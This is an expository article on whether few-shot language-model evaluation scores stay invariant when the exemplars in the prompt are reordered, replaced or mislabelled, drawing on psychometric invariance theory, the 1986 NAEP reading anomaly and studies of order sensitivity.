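# Measurement invariance of few-shot AI evaluations when the examples in the prompt change

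## How a few-shot test produces a score

A few-shot evaluation tests a language model by putting a few solved examples, called exemplars, before each question of the same kind. A prompt with a few exemplars is a few-shot prompt, and a prompt with none is zero-shot. Few-shot evaluation became common with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. It works because of in-context learning, which *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as performing a new task by conditioning on examples in the input, without updating the model's weights.

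A model with the same weights can get more or fewer of the same questions right if a tester reorders the exemplars, gives one of them a wrong answer or picks different ones. Psychometrics, the science of testing people, has dealt with a version of this problem for decades, because a test can be harder for one group than for another for reasons unrelated to ability. Psychometricians want tests to have measurement invariance, which means that at a given level of ability, the chance of each response does not depend on the testing conditions.

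### From a pool of exemplars to a number

LM Evaluation Harness is a widely used program for running such tests, with more than 60 benchmarks (standard sets of questions) built in. A prompt in its multiple-choice layout, with two exemplars, could look like this:

```
The following are questions (with answers) about general knowledge.

Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
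C. Mars
D. Saturn
Answer: B

Question: How many sides does a hexagon have?
A. Five
B. Eight
C. Seven
D. Six
Answer: D

Question: Which city is the capital of Italy?
A. Vienna
B. Lisbon
C. Rome
D. Athens
Answer:
```

The question about Italy is the item, meaning a single test question, and only the item counts towards the score. The question is modelled on a sample in LM Evaluation Harness' *Your First Task*.

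The tester builds the prompt from a pool of solved questions, normally a part of the dataset that contains no test items. The program draws the exemplars from the pool, puts them in some order, formats them all with one template and adds the test item at the end without its answer. A pool of 100 questions allows about 75 million possible sets of five exemplars, and about nine billion possible prompts once order counts.

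LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture* describes two ways the program can then read the answer. In multiple-choice mode, the model writes nothing. The program computes the probability the model gives each option as the next piece of text and takes the most probable as the answer. If the model gives C a probability of 0.6 and no other option more than 0.2, the answer is C, and the item scores 1 if C is correct. In generation mode, the model writes freely until it reaches a stop sequence, and the program searches the text for an answer and compares it with the key. One sample search rule in LM Evaluation Harness' *Scoring & Metrics* matches the words "The answer is" followed by a number, so a correct number in some other sentence would score 0.

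The last step is an average over items. Call one specific choice of exemplars, with their order and their labels, an exemplar condition, and suppose the tester runs the whole test under condition *c*. With *n* items, and with Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

$$S_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_{jc}$$

People who publish scores usually omit the *c*. They may add a standard error, which the harness computes. A model that gets 400 of 500 items right scores 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.018. That error reflects only the chance selection of the 500 items. If every item uses the same exemplar condition, the standard error doesn't measure how much the score would change under another condition.

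Many of the choices in this process have a software default, so nobody has to make them. The table lists the defaults given in LM Evaluation Harness's *Task Configuration Reference*, *CLI Reference* and *Configuration Files*.

| Choice | Default | What a tester could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exemplars | 0 | Ask for any number |
| Way of picking them | At random | Take the first ones in the pool, or write a fixed list |
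| Random seed for the draw | 1234 | Set another seed, or none |
| Text between exemplars | A blank line | Use any other string |
| Text between question and answer | One space | Use any other string |
| Chat template, which puts the prompt into the conversation format of a chat model | Off | Switch it on; each exemplar then becomes an earlier exchange in the conversation, unless the tester turns that off too |
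| Saving prompts and outputs | Off | Switch it on |

With a fixed seed, two laboratories that keep the defaults and run the same version of a task should draw the same exemplars, so each can reproduce the other's score. But fixing the seed doesn't make the draw typical. Seed 1235 would be just as defensible as the default seed, 1234, and laboratories that use only the default won't find out if 1235 gives a score three points lower.

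### What the number stands for

A test uses particular questions to measure something more general. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the key. The phenomenon is a latent trait, an ability or tendency that the score should reflect but that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts such traits with height, which anyone can measure directly. For reasoning, the best available evidence is indirect. Several tests of reasoning should agree more with one another than with tests of something else.

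The trait should also be attributed to whatever produced the scores. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), arranges every evaluation as a table with one row for each system under test and one column for each item. It points out that in tests of agents (models that act over many steps with tools), a row represents a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and handles its errors. If the scaffold contributes to the variation in scores, the "ability" in that row partly reflects the scaffold. The same applies to exemplars. A row labelled with a model's name represents a model plus an exemplar condition, and how much each contributes to the score has to be measured. Most benchmark designers don't collect the data to do this. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical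 tests to compare results.

All this matters more when someone acts on the score. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. An alignment evaluation, also called a propensity evaluation, tests how a model tends to behave, for instance whether it deceives its users or shows bias. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the model in September, contains both kinds, and they inform different decisions.

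The capability results bear on safeguards and access. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore uses classifiers to watch for such requests in real time and controls who can get an exemption. It also judged that the model cannot replace the scarce experts a team would need to make a novel weapon. The alignment results bear on how far people can rely on the model where its own actions could do damage. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", but it attributed the change to recent incidents, not a test score. Both assessments also draw on expert testers and monitoring of real use, so no single number decides either one.

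Exemplars can do different kinds of harm in tests of what a model can do and tests of how it tends to behave. In a test of what a model can do, the worst error is a score that is too low, because the developer may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Evaluators guard against this by elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what the model can do at the level the evaluation is meant to measure. Good exemplars can help with this. The same approach doesn't suit a test of how a model tends to behave. Exemplars that show honest answers may well produce honest answers, and the tester then learns something about imitation but little about how the model behaves without exemplars.

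### Where few-shot prompts remain in 2026

Few-shot prompts are less central than they were in GPT-3's time, but they are still the normal way to test a base model. A base model has been trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and has not been trained as an assistant. The examples in the prompt show it both the task and the form of the answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, gives base-model results on 24 benchmarks. The prompts for 20 of them included between one and 25 examples, most often five.

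DeepSeek used different methods to test the finished models, which had been trained as assistants. For mathematics, it gave the model each question with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. This instruction set the format of the answer, as exemplars do for a base model. For software tasks, it ran the model as an agent with a command line and a file editor, for up to 500 steps.

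The change of method makes it hard to compare the two stages of one model. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, the larger base model scored 55.2 with 25 exemplars. The finished version scored 45.0 without extended reasoning and 57.9 at maximum effort. The later training may have made the model lose some factual knowledge, which long reasoning then recovered. But the exemplars also raised the base model's score by an unknown amount, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports no run of the finished model with 25 exemplars to separate the two explanations.

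Dangerous-capability testing has moved even further from few-shot prompts. The automated part of Anthropic's biological suite consists mostly of long tasks for agents, such as designing RNA sequences with a two-hour limit on tool use, plus one multiple-choice virology test with images. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4, its benchmarks included software engineering, cybersecurity challenges and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles are a borderline case of few-shot testing because each contains a few solved pairs of input and output grids, but these examples define the puzzle, so changing them would change the test item.

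However, something close to few-shot prompting has come back as a form of elicitation. In one version of the RNA task, which Anthropic calls in-context iteration, each model received eight reports from attempts by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, along with their scores, and was told to improve on those attempts. The reports cover long graded attempts rather than short solved questions, but they serve the same purpose as few-shot examples. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure with the reports than without them.

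It is unclear how much of the gain came from the reports, because the models also had twice as many tokens and 24 hours of tool use instead of two. Anthropic gave every model the same eight reports, so the comparison between models is fair under that one condition. Testing invariance would mean checking whether the models rank in the same order with a different eight, which can't be done with a single set of reports.

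So the problem affects only some safety evaluations: comparisons of base models, multiple-choice and short-answer tests that use exemplars, older results from such tests that people still cite, and elicitation that puts earlier solutions in the prompt.

### Did the model change, or the instrument?

An exemplar perturbation changes the exemplar condition but not the test items. The quiz above can illustrate each type. To reorder the exemplars, a tester puts the hexagon question before the planet question, so that the last answer before the Italy question is B instead of D. To corrupt them, the tester keeps both questions but marks Venus as the planet closest to the Sun. To replace them, the tester uses two different questions, such as one on the currency of Japan and one on the author of *Hamlet*. The Italy question and the model stay the same in every case.

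Li and colleagues used only correct exemplars and still found that reordering them typically changed accuracy by roughly two percentage points, almost as much as replacing them did.

Anthropic's virology test illustrates how changing the instrument can affect a safety evaluation, although the change was to the software rather than the exemplars. Anthropic updated the test software to support the reasoning settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version, but Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 under the new one, reversing their ranking. Gaps of this size may be partly chance, and Anthropic does not regard them as meaningful differences in capability. They also did not affect any decision, because both models scored well above Anthropic's threshold, the human experts' average of 0.221, under both versions. If the threshold had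 been 0.57, the software version would have determined which model passed it.

When the examples in a prompt are only reordered, any shift in the score seems to be entirely or almost entirely measurement error, because the model's weights are fixed and a new order gives it no new information about the task. Replacing examples is harder to judge, because an example that demonstrates a method can enable a model to solve items it would otherwise fail, much as a worked solution helps a student who reads it just before an exam. The higher score is then real, but it applies to the model with that help. Whether to report it depends on whether the people the evaluator worries about would have the same help.

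## What measurement invariance means when the groups are prompts

Psychometricians usually test invariance between groups of people, such as men and women or speakers of two languages. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, built a theory on a definition that he credited to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper against giving human tests to AI models, write it as

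$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the latent trait, g is the group, and F is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, at any given level of the trait, the distribution of answers is the same in every group. One group may still score higher on average, as long as it has more of the trait.

Meredith expected the groups to be things like sex, ethnicity or age, but he wrote that their precise nature is immaterial. Wu, Li and Zumbo, in a paper on comparing countries, extend their advice to groups that received different interventions and to the same people at different times. So an exemplar condition, written e, can take the place of g:

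$$F(X \mid \xi, e) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

Suppose 100 models with the same general knowledge answer the quiz question about the capital of Italy. If 80 answer correctly after one set of exemplars, about 80 should answer correctly after another set. The example needs many models because a single model in multiple-choice mode gives the same answer every time, so its chance of being right is either 0 or 1.

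It is unclear where those 100 models would come from. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few pre-trained ones, so there are far fewer than 4,500 independent test-takers. Researchers also disagree about whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population. But models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a tester can give a model the same items under both exemplar conditions without the first attempt affecting the second.

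Invariance is always relative to a particular grouping. Meredith warned that a test can be invariant between men and women but not once someone also splits them by age. Similarly, two sets of exemplars may give equal results on average while different orders of one set do not. A test can also be invariant across exemplars but not across models. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on legal questions can raise a model's average, and Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to call that a rise in general intelligence. Meredith regarded invariance as a useful idealization that nobody can conclusively establish in practice.

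### Four levels of invariance

Checking the whole distribution of answers is hard, so psychometricians check parts of it with a factor model:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\xi + \varepsilon$$

Suppose a mathematics test has several subtests, each scored from 0 to 100, and ξ is a model's mathematical ability, set to 0 for the average model. For the algebra subtest, the intercept τ is 60 and the loading λ is 10. An average model should score 60, and a model one unit above average should score 70. The residual ε covers everything else that affects a model's algebra score, such as an unusual amount of algebra in its training data.

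There are four levels of invariance, and each adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same under exemplar sets A and B | What a tester can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which subtests depend on the trait, and in which direction | No numbers yet; the subtests seem to reflect the same trait under both sets |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | Gaps between models: 10 points in algebra mean one unit of ability under both sets |
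| Scalar | Also the intercepts τ | Average scores of models tested with A and models tested with B |
| Strict | Also the variance of the residuals ε | A single model's score and a pass mark, even if the two come from different sets |

Meredith's data illustrate the danger of pooling groups without checking for invariance. He analysed 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, most of them in their early fifties. Three factors were enough when he modelled the sexes separately and let some averages and variances differ. When he pooled them, he needed a fourth factor for a good fit, and that factor made sense only if one knew it represented the difference between men and women. A leaderboard that mixes zero-shot and five-shot results could produce the same kind of artefact, an apparent ability that reflects only the difference in the number of examples in the prompt.

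The strict level matters because a difference in noise between exemplar sets can change how many models pass. Suppose the pass mark is 68 and a group of equally able models has an expected score of 66 under both sets. If the standard deviation of their scores is 1 under set A and 4 under set B, about 2% of them pass under A and about 31% under B. Meredith made this argument about hiring, where equally qualified applicants from two groups would have different chances of getting the job. Other psychometricians think the scalar level is usually enough.

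When single items are scored right or wrong, noise also changes the average score. Meredith describes a model in which each item has a hidden continuous score, and the answer is right if that score reaches a threshold. If the expected hidden score is one point above the threshold, 84% of equally able models answer correctly when the residual standard deviation is 1, and 69% do when it is 2. If the expected score is one point below the threshold, the same extra noise raises the success rate from 16% to 31%. Exemplars that only add noise would therefore seem to make easy items harder and hard items easier.

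Comparing two individual scores requires even stricter conditions. In *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, Sočan (2026) works out the expected level of the trait from the score, as a user of the test must. This estimate depends on omega, the share of the variation in total scores that the trait accounts for. Suppose one laboratory tests its model with set A, where omega is 0.9, and another tests a rival with set B, where omega is 0.7. Both models score two units above average. If the two groups of models have the same average ability, the best estimates of the trait are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, even though the scores are equal. Sočan found that this discrepancy is small when omega is high and similar in both groups.

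### Three ways for scores to move

Suppose a tester runs two models under exemplar sets A and B. The scores could change in these three ways, among others.

| Case | Model 1 with A | Model 1 with B | Model 2 with A | Model 2 with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 |
| Model-specific shift | 70 | 62 | 60 | 66 |
| Offsetting item shifts | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 |

In the uniform shift, each model scores five points lower with set B than with set A. The gap between the models is still 10 points, so either set is enough to tell which model is better and by how much. But if a regulator has set a pass mark of 68, Model 1 passes with A and fails with B. In the factor model, the intercept drops from 60 to 55 and the loading stays at 10, so metric invariance holds but scalar invariance fails. This is fairly easy to fix if other models also lose five points, because the regulator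 can use a pass mark of 63 for set B.

A shift that differs between models is a more serious problem. Model 1 leads by 10 points with A and trails by four with B. If a single trait explained all the scores and Model 1 had one unit more of it, the loading under B would have to be −4, so models that are better at mathematics would score lower. More plausibly, the scores under B also depend on something else, such as how readily a model copies the style of its exemplars. Meredith made a similar point about people, that group differences in seemingly unimportant traits can make items look biased. Chance could also reverse a ranking, but on a 500-item test a 14-point change in the gap would be more than three standard errors. No single correction would work for both models, and a third model would need its own runs with both sets of exemplars.

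Psychometricians say an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when the chance of a correct answer differs between conditions at the same trait level. When these differences cancel out across items, the total score doesn't change. Suppose Model 1 gets 70% of the items right in each half of the test with A, but 80% in one half and 60% in the other with B. Its total stays at 70% only because equal numbers of items became easier and harder. On a shorter test with 40 of the items that became easier and 10 of those that became harder, Model 1 would score 70% with A but 76% with B.

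### Reliability and robustness

Neither "reliable" nor "robust" means the same as "invariant", though people often use both words for tests that are stable in some way. A reliable test gives similar results when repeated. In the uniform shift, a tester might get about 70 on each of ten runs with set A and about 65 on each of ten runs with set B, so the test is reliable under each set but not invariant. A test can also be invariant but unreliable. With only ten items, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 14 points, so scores will vary a lot between batches of questions even if the exemplars have no effect.

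The same experiment can test either reliability or invariance. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Coda-Forno and colleagues, who gave 12 models an anxiety questionnaire in alternate forms and with the answer options shuffled. They treated the shuffled versions as repetitions of one test to assess its reliability. To test invariance, a researcher would treat each version as a group and check whether models with the same level of the trait answer alike in all of them.

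Robustness usually means that a score changes little when the input changes. A model that always answers A is perfectly robust to new exemplars. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, it scores 25% every time, regardless of what it knows. Sühr and colleagues describe a similar effect in personality tests, where some models repeat one option and still get average scores close to human averages because some statements are reverse-scored. Answers like these even satisfy Meredith's equation, since they don't depend on the exemplars or anything else, so invariance is useful only if the test also reflects the trait.

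A score can also move without any failure of invariance, if the exemplars changed the trait itself.

### The identification problem

The uniform shift has two possible explanations. Set B may have made the algebra subtest five points harder for every model. Or it may have lowered every model's mathematical ability by half a unit, which is worth five points when the loading is 10. In general, if the exemplars lower the trait by an amount *d*, the expected score is

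$$\tau + \lambda(\xi - d) = (\tau - \lambda d) + \lambda\xi$$

The left side describes weaker models taking the same test, and the right side describes the same models taking a harder test. Both sides give the same expected score for every model, so more data of the same kind won't show which description is right. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

Having several subtests narrows the possibilities. If geometry has a loading of 4, a loss of half a unit of ability should lower the algebra score by five points and the geometry score by two. If both scores fall by five points, lower ability can't be the whole explanation. But working out how much of the fall it does explain requires assuming that at least one subtest kept its difficulty. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993), which compared mood ratings from Minnesota and China,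 likewise notes that a common scale for two groups requires full or partial invariance of the indicators. In a few-shot test, every item follows the same exemplars, so it is hard to name an item whose difficulty they could not have changed.

A prompt can also change the test and the test-taker together. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which is about models that imitate particular people, treats the prompt as part of the measuring instrument. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, uses prompt configurations as the groups and holds that they alter both the task's difficulty and the model's capability. Examples in the prompt can have both effects. A line such as "Answer: B" shows the model how to format its answer, much like the instructions on an exam paper, while a worked solution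 can also give it a method.

The thesis applied its method, PrismEval, to five open-weight models and 6,005 prompt configurations. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and the models differed systematically in how sensitive they were to it. The difference in sensitivity is more troublesome, because it suggests that real shifts are often model-specific and that testers can't correct them by adding the same number of points to every score. A small set of tasks also shifted in difficulty differently from the rest, which the thesis attributes to ambiguity in those tasks.

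Evaluators have to settle part of the identification problem by choosing how to define the trait. They can define it as what the model's weights allow it to do across all reasonable prompts. The trait then can't change with the prompt, so any shift in scores between prompts is attributed to the instrument. Or they can define it as what the model can do with the information it has been given, in which case good exemplars can raise it. Either definition works, but evaluators should choose one before they see the scores. Otherwise they can too easily attribute a higher score to the model and a lower one to the prompt.

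### The 1986 reading anomaly

American education officials faced a similar problem in the 1980s. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a national sample of students in reading and other subjects. At the time, the sample included about 100,000 students aged 9, 13 and 17. NAEP's 1986 results showed steep drops in reading since 1984 among the 9- and 17-year-olds.

Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that officials doubted the drops because the 13-year-olds had done about as well as before, scores in other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar decline. NAEP delayed publication and looked for causes. One suggestion was that students had been upset because some testing took place on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded, but this did not lead to an explanation.

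Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They thought that changes in the assessment process might have lowered the scores, but they couldn't estimate the effect from the existing data. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a panel of 15 experts then put most of the blame on test design and administration. NAEP had held the 1986 test 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and had asked students more background questions. One panel member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and that a shift away from phonics may have hurt weaker 9-year-olds. The majority replied that curricula don't change that fast. The scores alone couldn't settle the disagreement, so each side relied on what it believed about schools and tests.

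In 1988, NAEP collected more helpful data by giving both the 1984 test and the 1986 test to students that year, which statisticians call a bridge. If similar students do worse on one version than on the other, two years of schooling can't be the reason. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that reading had declined only slightly by 1986 and had recovered by 1988, as Rothman (1990) reported in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. The large drops probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It still called the results "not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its trends.

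NAEP followed that advice by splitting the assessment in two, as Kolen recounts in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*. The main test can change as teaching changes, while a separate trend test keeps the same booklets and procedures from one assessment to the next. According to *Context Effects*, part of NAEP's technical documentation, context had caused so much trouble because the statistical model assumes that a student's chance of answering an item does not depend on where the item appears or what surrounds it. This assumption is never quite true, and the resulting errors can be unacceptably large when the real change is small.

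A test can become easier or harder even when its questions stay the same. Kolen gives the example of a NAEP question about acid rain, used four times between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because the news covered acid rain more and not because students had learned more science. A fixed few-shot prompt has a similar weakness, since the test questions may appear in the training data of newer models.

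An evaluator who wants to change the exemplars in a long-running test can build a bridge by running the old and new exemplars on the same models. This measures the shift in scores and separates it from any difference between older and newer models. But the bridge is less useful for models than it was for students. We can safely assume that moving a question to another booklet doesn't make a 9-year-old a worse reader, but new exemplars that demonstrate a method the old ones lacked may change a model's ability.

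### Which changes should leave the trait alone

Reordering the examples gives the model no new information, so any shift in scores beyond chance is a failure of invariance under either definition of the trait. The exception is when the examples build on one another, as when the second solution uses a result from the first, because shuffling them then changes the information in the prompt.

Replacing the exemplars should leave the trait unchanged only if the old and new ones are comparable. The equivalent in human testing is a parallel form, a second version of an exam with different questions but the same expected scores and precision. Two sets of exemplars come close to this if a tester draws both at random from one pool, or from two pools with the same subjects, difficulty, length and style of answer. Even then, only the averages over many draws should match. Two particular sets of five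 may give different scores because one happens to include a question very similar to a test item. If one pool gives only answers and the other shows every step, the sets aren't parallel forms, and a difference in scores may reflect the value of seeing the steps.

Wrong labels change the information in the prompt. Suppose a tester marks Venus as the planet closest to the Sun and the model then gets the Italy question wrong. The model may have lost track of the task, or it may have inferred from the exemplar that it should give wrong answers. That inference would be a reasonable use of the evidence in the prompt, and it wouldn't show that the model knows less geography. Whether a lower score with wrong labels is a failure of invariance therefore depends on how the evaluator defines the trait. It is a failure if the trait is knowledge stored in the weights, because wrong labels don't change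 that knowledge. But if the evaluator wants to know how well a model resists misleading examples, the wrong labels are part of the task, and a test with correct labels would measure something else.

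## Reordering the exemplars

### Why order matters to a model that reads left to right

Most language models process each word of a prompt using only the words before it. Suppose the exemplars are a negative film review followed by a positive one. The model processes the positive review with the negative one as context, but not the reverse. Swapping the reviews changes how the model represents each one and which is closer to the test item.

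Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that labels near the end of the prompt have too much influence, which they called recency bias. They used the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to label film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. When three positive exemplars came before one negative exemplar, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test sentences negative, although only half were.

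They also found majority-label bias, a tendency to repeat the most common label in the prompt. This bias can't cause an order effect by itself, because reordering doesn't change the label counts. But if later exemplars have more influence, two positive exemplars followed by two negative ones act like a prompt with a negative majority, and GPT-3 answered "negative" too often after such prompts. Recency also affected free-text answers. On a test of factual recall with four exemplars, the model repeated the last exemplar's answer 26.8% of the time, though that answer was correct only 10.7% of the time. For the first exemplar, the figures were 20.7% and 12.2%.

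Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced recency bias in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to its attention heads, which are components that copy information from earlier in the text. Their prompts contained up to 12 sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". About 90 heads retrieve the labels of exemplars that resemble the test sentence, and they draw more on late exemplars than on early ones. About two dozen other heads counteract this by making the most recent label less likely. When Gao and Gao disabled those heads, the model favoured whichever label came last. A model's overall recency bias therefore seems to depend on the balance between these two groups, and there is no reason to expect the same balance in every model.

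Other evidence on recency bias is mixed. *SMMILE* (2025) found it in models that answer medical questions about images. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that some models favour early content and others late content, and that this can change with prompt length. *AMEL* (2026) put five biased messages into 50-message conversations and found about the same effect whether they were at the start, at the end or spread throughout. That experiment tested two small models and used conversation history, not exemplars, but it is a reason not to assume that the last exemplar always matters most.

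### The first measurements, on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues drew ten random sets of four SST-2 exemplars and tested the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with all 24 orders of each set. They reported that changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%, near the best results of the time. With just two exemplars, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came before the positive one and 51.3% when the same two reviews were reversed.

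For one prompt that produced too many positive answers, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy would be 94% if a review were labeled positive only when the model gave "positive" a probability of at least 0.68, instead of the usual 0.5. The prompt had raised the probability of "positive" for many items together, so some of the errors came from the scoring rule, and the model may still have been able to tell good reviews from bad ones.

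In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested order more broadly, running four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3 on 11 text-classification datasets with 256 test items each. They tried 24 orders of each of five exemplar sets on most models, but only 12 orders of two sets on the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) because it was expensive.

On SST-2, the standard deviation across all these runs was 10.7 percentage points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and only 0.6 for the largest. But on Subj, a test of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the largest model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. The smaller model had 2.9, but only because it failed under nearly every order. Its average accuracy was 49.1%, while guessing gives 50%.

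Lu and colleagues also checked whether an order that works for one model works for another. They ranked the 24 orders of one set by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings. The correlation between the two sizes of GPT-3 was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero with 24 orders. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next largest. This shift is model-specific, so even an order that two laboratories agree on may suit one model and not the other.

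### Is order as important as the choice of exemplars?

Testers have usually paid more attention to which exemplars they use than to their order. Li and colleagues compared exemplar choice and order in 15 models. For each dataset, they built ten exemplar sets and ran each set in ten orders, with 500 test items. The prompts had two exemplars per label in classification tasks, or 8 to 28 in total, and eight exemplars in mathematics tasks.

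Comparing different sets fairly requires defining what it means for them to be in the same order. Li and colleagues first sorted each set alphabetically for mathematics, and by label and then alphabetically for classification. They then applied the same ten shuffles to every sorted set. For example, one shuffle might put the fifth exemplar first and the second exemplar last in every set.

Let $a_{ij}$ be the accuracy with set *i* and shuffle *j*. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation across the ten shuffles of one set, averaged over the sets:

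$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \text{std}(a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,10})$$

Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across the ten sets under one shuffle, averaged over the shuffles:

$$\text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \text{std}(a_{1,j},\dots,a_{10,j})$$

Averaged over models and datasets, order sensitivity was 1.97 percentage points and selection sensitivity was 2.25 percentage points. The table shows results for some of the models, in percentage points.

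| Model | Order | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 |
| DeepSeek Distill 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.34 | 1.98 |

Averaged across datasets, larger models were usually more stable than smaller ones of the same family, but Llama 3 8B was less stable than the 1B and 3B versions. Order sensitivity also varied widely between datasets. Gemma-3 27B had an order sensitivity below one point on five of the seven datasets but 5.3 points on MMLU. Llama 3 8B reached 8.8 points on DBPedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories.

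In classification, order and selection mattered about equally. On AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, order sensitivity was 2.73 points and selection sensitivity was 2.75. In mathematics, selection mattered more than order. Selection sensitivity was 2.20 points on GSM8K and 2.23 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while order sensitivity was 1.39 and 1.68, respectively. This may be because a mathematics exemplar can demonstrate a useful method, which remains in the prompt regardless of the exemplar's position.

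The comparison probably somewhat overstates the importance of selection. Two sets under the same shuffle still contain different texts in different places, so the selection figure includes some chance effects of order. Properly separating the effects of selection and order requires variance components, which a later section explains.

Li and colleagues also searched for good orders by trying up to 128 random ones, choosing the best on 1,000 development items and scoring it on the 500 test items. The chosen order achieved about 99% of the accuracy of the best order on the test items in classification, and over 95% in mathematics and other tasks with written answers. In one extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on DBPedia rose from an average of 32.6% to 63.7%. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, used a more elaborate search and raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Subj from 79.2% to 86.8% with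 32 exemplars. A laboratory could therefore gain several points over a rival's model of equal ability by searching for the best order for its own model and running the rival's with the default order.

The good orders did not carry over to other datasets. Across nine models, the average order scored 14.8% on MATH, the best order for MATH scored 18.8%, and the best order for GSM8K scored only 14.5%. The best order for MATH scored 40.0% on GSM8K, the same as the average order. This isn't very surprising, because the two datasets have different exemplars. Only a rule such as "put the alphabetically fifth exemplar first" can carry over, and it is hard to see why such a rule would help with both.

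The study also tested only in English, and all its models except GPT-5-nano are open ones with at most 27 billion parameters. It reports no repeated runs with the same order, so if some models generated their answers with any randomness, part of the apparent order effect would come from that randomness. Order effects aren't always large. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) shuffled exemplars in classification and regression tasks and found a standard deviation of about 11% of the average loss, which it treats as minor.

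### Coin flips and shared shifts

A standard deviation of two points sounds small, but on 500 items it is surprisingly large. The following calculation does not appear in Li and colleagues' paper, although it uses their numbers. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the items are coin flips, meaning that each new order makes them right or wrong at random and independently of one another, while the other answers never change. A coin flip scored 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25, so with *n* items the standard deviation of the score across orders is

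$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 f}{n}}$$

Solving for *f* with the average order sensitivity gives

$$f = \frac{\sigma^2 n}{0.25} = \frac{0.0197^2 \times 500}{0.25} \approx 0.78$$

Some orders probably shift the answers to many items together, as recency bias does when it makes "negative" more probable for every review. If reordering affected each item independently, the models would have to answer about 78% of the items by coin flip, and they could not be expected to score above 61% even if they got all the others right. Several of them scored much higher than that on DBPedia.

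For Gemma-2 9B, with an order sensitivity of 0.0115, the same formula gives 26%, which independent flips could explain. Even if every item were a coin flip, the standard deviation would be only 0.0224. Four models exceed this: Llama 3 8B, both DeepSeek Distill models and, narrowly, GPT-5-nano.

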